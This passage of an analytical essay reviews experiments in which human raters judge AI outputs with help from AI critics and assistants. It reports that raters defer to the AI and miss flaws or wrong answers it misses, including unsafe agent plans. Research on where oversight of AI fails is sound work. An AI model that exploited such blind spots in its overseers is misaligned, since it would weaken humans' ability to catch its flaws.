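The last two rows assume that raters respond as people did in the letter search and find both kinds of flaw equally easily when working alone. Training has removed two-thirds of the flaws, but it has also pushed the critic's coverage below break-even, even though the critic hasn't changed. The raters learned to trust the critic on earlier answers, where it worked well, like the readers in the 2004 experiment. If subtle flaws are harder for people to find too, raters will miss more of them than the table suggests, with or without the critic. Developers can counter the fall in coverage by retraining the critic on the newer answers, but only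 for flaws that somebody has recognised.

A flaw that raters miss can earn a high rating and so become more common in the next model, whereas missed cancers don't increase the number of similar cancers in next year's patients. This difference should worry AI companies most, because it could turn a modest loss on flaws the critic doesn't mention into a growing one.

Missed cancers also tend to be found eventually, so the registry studies and the Swedish trial could count many of them. No comparable registry exists for flaws in AI outputs. Some will be found when a program crashes or a customer complains, but an unsupported claim in an answer used as training data may never be noticed.

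Raters are easier to test than radiologists, though. Researchers needed six months to slip 50 mammograms with cancer into a screening service's normal workload, whereas someone can write a known flaw into an answer in minutes and check whether the critic and the rater catch it. Planting errors, which Alberdi and colleagues proposed for CAD, could measure a rater's reliance on the critic and reduce it. But people can only plant flaws they know how to write, so raters could become good at finding those and still miss the flaws that a model has learned to produce because nobody noticed them.

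## Experiments on human raters with AI help

The best-known experiments with AI critics are OpenAI's, from 2022 and 2024. Both found that people with a critic report more flaws than people without one. Neither reported how well people found the flaws the critic missed, so they can't settle the first prediction, that raters with a critic will find fewer of those flaws. Later studies mostly tested other kinds of AI help, such as verdicts and search results. These are less like critiques, but the researchers separated the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong.

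### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked raters to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. A summary of a story's setting, for instance, might fail to mention that the story takes place in a video game. Raters worked alone in one condition, and in the other they saw up to eight critiques from a language model, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt any of them with a click.

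Some of the summaries came from the same model, some from people writing honestly, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw in them. Six raters worked on each question, one with help and one without for each type of summary.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of raters' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
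| Model's summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The share of valid critiques barely changed with the model's help, so raters didn't find the extra flaws by accepting whatever it suggested. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether critiques were valid and whether each rater had found the hidden flaw.

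Across all the summaries, raters with critiques reported about 50% more flaws than unaided raters. For every ten flaws an unaided rater found, a rater with the model's list reported about 15, of which about ten came from the list and five from their own reading. Raters with the list were therefore finding about half as many flaws themselves. That could be harmless if the list already covered five of the ten flaws an unaided rater would find, since only five would be left. If it covered only two, eight would be left, and raters missed three that they would have found alone.

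The result for hidden flaws is just as ambiguous. Suppose the list included the hidden flaw 40% of the time, and raters reported it in three-quarters of those cases. To reach 45% overall, they would have had to find 25% of the flaws that weren't on the list, about the same share as unaided raters found. If the list included half of the hidden flaws and raters reported 85% of those, they would have found only 5% of the rest.

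Anyone could now check which is closer to the truth, because Saunders and colleagues released the lists, the critiques that raters adopted or wrote, and descriptions of the hidden flaws. The check would compare raters with and without the list on the misleading summaries for which the list didn't mention the hidden flaw. This comparison would be fair because unaided raters worked on the same summaries.

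With the list, raters reported 0.24 critiques per summary that were both valid and novel, compared with 0.18 without it. This is at most weak evidence against the first prediction. The difference is well within the margin of error, and "novel" presumably means that the summary's author hadn't thought of the flaw, in which case the model could have supplied it.

The experiment can't test the second prediction, that the loss will be largest where the critic reports nothing, because the model had to write a critique even of a perfect summary. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognise a flawed summary without naming the flaw. A developer could tell raters when the model judges a summary to be flawed, as a warning that its list of flaws is probably incomplete, although the researchers didn't try this.

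### Bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in Python code from ChatGPT. Their raters came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Some wrote critiques from scratch, while others started with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Further raters then compared the critiques without knowing the source of each.

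These judges preferred the assisted critiques to the unaided ones 60.4% of the time, and preferred critiques from CriticGPT alone to the unaided ones 62.8% of the time. Assisted raters missed fewer serious bugs than unaided raters, but their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contributed mainly by filtering, as assisted critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than unaided critiques. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives a flattering picture of the human-model teams by comparing them with unaided raters on completeness and with CriticGPT alone on false flaws.

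Raters often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. They may have stopped searching for problems themselves, or CriticGPT may have already listed everything they would have found. McAleese and colleagues did not report these cases separately.

They had nearly ideal material for doing so. To train CriticGPT, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and to check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. When a critic mentions a bug on some attempts but not others, researchers could show one group of raters a critique that mentions the bug, a second group a critique of the same code that doesn't, and a third no critique. All three groups would be looking for the same bug, so its difficulty couldn't explain differences in how often they found it, as difficulty can with unmarked cancers.

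CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating to a similar degree for only 6% of such answers. Part of that difference must come from selection, because the raters with critiques saw only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. In this exercise, raters did not recheck the other answers, so they could not have caught flaws that CriticGPT missed there.

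In one experiment, raters had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without being able to run the code. Giving them critiques of both solutions made no significant difference, and the researchers suspected that the critic couldn't spot the bugs. If raters had relied on such a critic, they should have done worse than unaided raters. They didn't, which counts mildly against the first prediction, but they may have ignored both critiques because neither was useful.

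CriticGPT averaged about four comments per critique, and McAleese and colleagues did not report raters' results separately for cases where it made no comments, so their results can't test the second prediction either. Newer tools could test it. In a later post on its alignment blog, OpenAI says that CriticGPT shaped its methods but wasn't suitable for practical use, and describes a code reviewer that developers can instruct to report either everything it finds or only the most critical and certain problems. With the stricter instruction, the reviewer will presumably make no comments on much of the code, and programmers will have to decide how carefully to read it.

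### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, nine with AI help and one without, on the sentence-checking task in which unaided people were correct about three-quarters of the time. Their AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

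The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, many more than individual people were. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among several unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time.

The main results come from these 280 sentences, which a sensible company would send to people while letting the AI decide the rest. The test is therefore a little like Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiment, where the aid was also wrong unusually often. Each condition had about 72 participants, and nobody took part in more than one. The table shows how often individual raters were right in six of the conditions.

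| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Below unaided (P < 0.001) |
| The same, with the AI's confidence | 84% | Below unaided (P < 0.001) |
| Arguments for two opposing verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

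Raters who saw verdicts and reasoning gained about 15 points in accuracy when the AI was right. A loss of about 22 points on the sentences it got wrong would cancel that gain, and overall accuracy in these conditions did not improve significantly. Showing only the verdict seemed to do less harm. When the verdict was wrong, these raters were less accurate than the unaided group, but the difference was not significant.

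The interface warned raters in several places that the AI's evidence and summary could mislead them, and in some conditions it also showed that the AI's confidence was low. Neither was enough to prevent the harm. In Kunar's laboratory, the first, milder warning about wrong marks was also not enough.

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. The AI did the tedious part and left the conclusion to the rater. Highlighting every item in a noisy display, which reduced errors in visual search, similarly helps people look without telling them what they will find. Jain and colleagues detected no harm from evidence when the AI's verdict was wrong, though they could have missed a small loss of accuracy.

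Raters who saw opposing arguments did about as well as those without help, whether the AI was right or wrong. They may have ignored the arguments, which were much longer than the text in any other condition.

These results partly test the first prediction, which concerns only missed flaws, where the AI accepts an inaccurate sentence. Jain and colleagues combined these with false alarms, where the AI rejects an accurate one. They could presumably separate the two, because their high-quality reference labels show which sentences were inaccurate. Even then, a verdict of "accurate" is stronger reassurance than a critic's silence. It resembles Patterson and Kunar's "Cancer Absent" message more than a mammogram with no marks.

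The researchers sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, but they note that an AI can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence. In such a case, the evidence-only group saw useful help that the table counts as wrong.

### When raters get better

Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave of experiments with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped on the sentences the AI was unsure about, and the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, now reduced the odds of a correct rating by about 27% (P = 0.004).

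This supports the fourth prediction, that strong raters will lose more than weak ones. The mammography evidence for it came from only six readers, whereas Jain and colleagues' third wave had about 470 people in each experiment. The researchers did not select these participants for high scores, so regression to the mean is much less of a concern.

The two findings aren't quite the same, however, because Jain and colleagues compared one pool of raters at different times, while Povyakalo and colleagues compared stronger and weaker readers in a single trial. Practice may also have changed how Jain's raters used the help, or the less able ones may have dropped out.

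The result could arise even if skilled raters are no easier to mislead, because they have more accuracy to lose. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the sentences where its confidence was low. On those sentences, a rater who is right 60% of the time loses nothing on average by adopting the AI's verdict, while one who is right 80% of the time loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy. Raters who improve therefore need to become more selective about when they follow the AI to avoid losing accuracy.

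### Researching an answer after seeing it

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who had seen an AI's answer, knew the AI was usually right, and had to decide whether to believe it. The title refers to people's tendency to favour information that fits what they already think. In both studies, the AI was right exactly 75% of the time, so participants could score 75% by always agreeing with it.

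In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. They recorded a first guess, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model scored significantly higher, at 75%, when the researchers asked it the questions directly.

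Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (37.5%) ended up with the correct answer to it. Given the overall score, this implies that participants were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. In 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot had switched to arguing for the correct answer, so the participants' scepticism doesn't explain all of the 37.5%. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in what the chatbot told them or used its information to work out the answer. A more consistent model would give them fewer such clues.

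Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. That result is weak evidence for showing raters both sides, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and the opposing arguments in Jain and colleagues' experiment had no such effect.

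The second study gave people far more time. It recruited 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, which isn't a significant difference.

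Participants each did about 16 hours of research if they used the full time, but they scored no better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 without reading it. Recchia and colleagues also found that participants grew more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

The list of questions may even have done some harm. In the first wave of 67 participants, those who had the list scored 72% and the others 74%, a small but significant difference. The difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Splitting the results by wave wasn't part of the main plan, so either result could be due to chance. Experts had checked the lists for the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Every list had at least one item that seemed likely to lead a non-expert in a useful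 direction, but often fewer than half of the items did. A rater who worked through such a list would use much of the 20 minutes on points that didn't matter.

Looking at evidence helped raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment but apparently not in Recchia's. One difference is that Recchia's participants read a confident answer before they started to search, whereas Jain's evidence-only group never saw a verdict. It also matters that few people can judge in 20 minutes what they find out about surgery or Lojban grammar. An experiment that gave some raters the evidence before the AI's answer and others the same evidence after it could separate the two explanations.

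Participants in both studies still deferred to the AI after recording their own opinion before seeing the AI's, the precaution that the sixth prediction is about. But their first opinions were close to guesses, so there was little careful judgement to preserve, and the studies provide almost no evidence about experts who read the whole output first.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier, more hopeful study. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. They suspected that people did well by cross-examining the model. The reanalysis found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests a simpler strategy, in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept the model's.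 This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

People probably ask more follow-up questions when a question is hard, and that alone could explain the reanalysis's link between longer conversations and wrong answers. The reanalysis also doesn't explain why people who used the model did better on the reading-comprehension questions in the same study. But it is a good reason not to treat Bowman and colleagues' result as proof that people can evaluate a model's arguments.

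### Eight datasets in 2026

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues published the broadest test so far, with 416 raters and eight sets of questions that included spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans. In one kind of help, Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could change. Both kinds of help show raters an AI's opinion, though neither is a critic. The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters.

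| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Pre-filled subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All questions, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Change when the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Model wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Model wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

These results match the third prediction. Overall accuracy changed by at most two points, while accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell by 16 and 14 points. The break-even formula for CAD also applies here if the share of questions the model gets right replaces coverage. Sonnet needed to be right on 69% of questions for its help to do no net harm, and it was right on 65%. Gemini needed to be right on 56%, and it was right on 63%.

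The losses came on questions that Sonnet got wrong, where people are most useful. Without help, raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. When raters saw Sonnet's candidate answers, that share was about 7%. A company that uses raters to catch its model's mistakes would have lost nearly half of those corrections. They may be hard to use anyway, because somebody has to know when to trust the person over the model. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the two answers, and on average the rules did slightly worse than always taking the better source's answer.

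One set of questions came close to measuring missed flaws by asking raters whether detailed plans for an AI agent were safe. Without help, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans. They recognised 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the pre-filled subtasks, though they correctly passed more of the safe plans. Readers in the UK trial of CAD showed a similar pattern when the software left something unmarked.

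When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deceptive answers and 16% of the time on questions about values. Picking at random from three answers would do better. Raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so either its reasons for that answer were more persuasive, or people and the model tend to make the same mistakes. On a large set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters had little to do except approve its work.

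Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and warn against reading them as effects of the help. They also sorted the questions by what each model answered when working alone, which may differ from what it told a particular rater. On two of the datasets, the model could search the web when working alone but not when helping. On one of these, a set of factual questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points, and some of that drop may have occurred because the assistant was poorly informed. Still, the same pattern appeared with two models and two forms of help, and it matches what Jain and colleagues found when they assigned conditions to separate groups.

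### Reviewing the critique or the work

Peer review of scientific papers offers a small example of people supervising a full AI critique. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever criticises a paper should not also decide how much the criticism counts. They tried one version of this on a single borderline submission. ChatGPT wrote a critique without a score, and four people noted where they agreed, where they disagreed and what important points it had left out.

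All four said this was easier than ordinary reviewing. Two chose to consult the original manuscript, which suggests that the other two judged the critique without it. Someone who hasn't opened the paper may notice a muddled or unfair criticism, but will almost certainly miss a flaw that the critique omits. The format steers people towards the critique's points because it asks them to agree or disagree with those points. The request to list omissions counteracts this, but only for people who go back to the paper. Four people and one submission are too few to show how common either habit is.

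*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contrasting design for video captioning. Trained annotators first label details that people easily overlook when they write a caption, such as camera shake or a shift of focus. A model drafts a caption from those labels, the annotator criticises the draft, and the model revises it. The annotator can't skip the labelling because the draft depends on it. That seems a better safeguard than asking raters for a first opinion that nobody uses. Cen and colleagues report that their whole workflow beat manual editing of captions, but that result doesn't show how much the early labelling contributed.

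### The predictions against the results

The experiments so far have not contradicted any of the six predictions, but three of the predictions have not been properly tested. In the table, "partly supported" means that the results are in the predicted direction but come from a different comparison than the one the prediction describes.

| Prediction | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raters find fewer of the flaws the critic doesn't mention | Partly supported | Accuracy fell where the AI was wrong in Shi and colleagues' study, and in Jain and colleagues' when raters saw verdicts with reasoning. Evidence alone did no detectable harm. Neither study separated missed flaws from false alarms. |
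| 2. The loss is largest where the critic reports nothing | Untested | The critic of Saunders and colleagues had to criticise every summary, and McAleese and colleagues did not report separately on answers for which theirs had no comments. |
| 3. Average accuracy hides the loss | Supported | In Shi and colleagues' study, a 16-point fall where the model was wrong changed the average by less than a point. |
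| 4. Strong raters lose more than weak ones | Partly supported | The AI's full output harmed Jain and colleagues' practised raters, but the study compared waves, not stronger and weaker individuals. |
| 5. Raters who confirm one flaw stop looking sooner | Untested | None of these studies varied whether an output contained an obvious first flaw. |
| 6. A first rating helps only if the first look stays careful | Untested | Recchia and colleagues recorded first opinions, but did not compare them with those of people who expected no help. |
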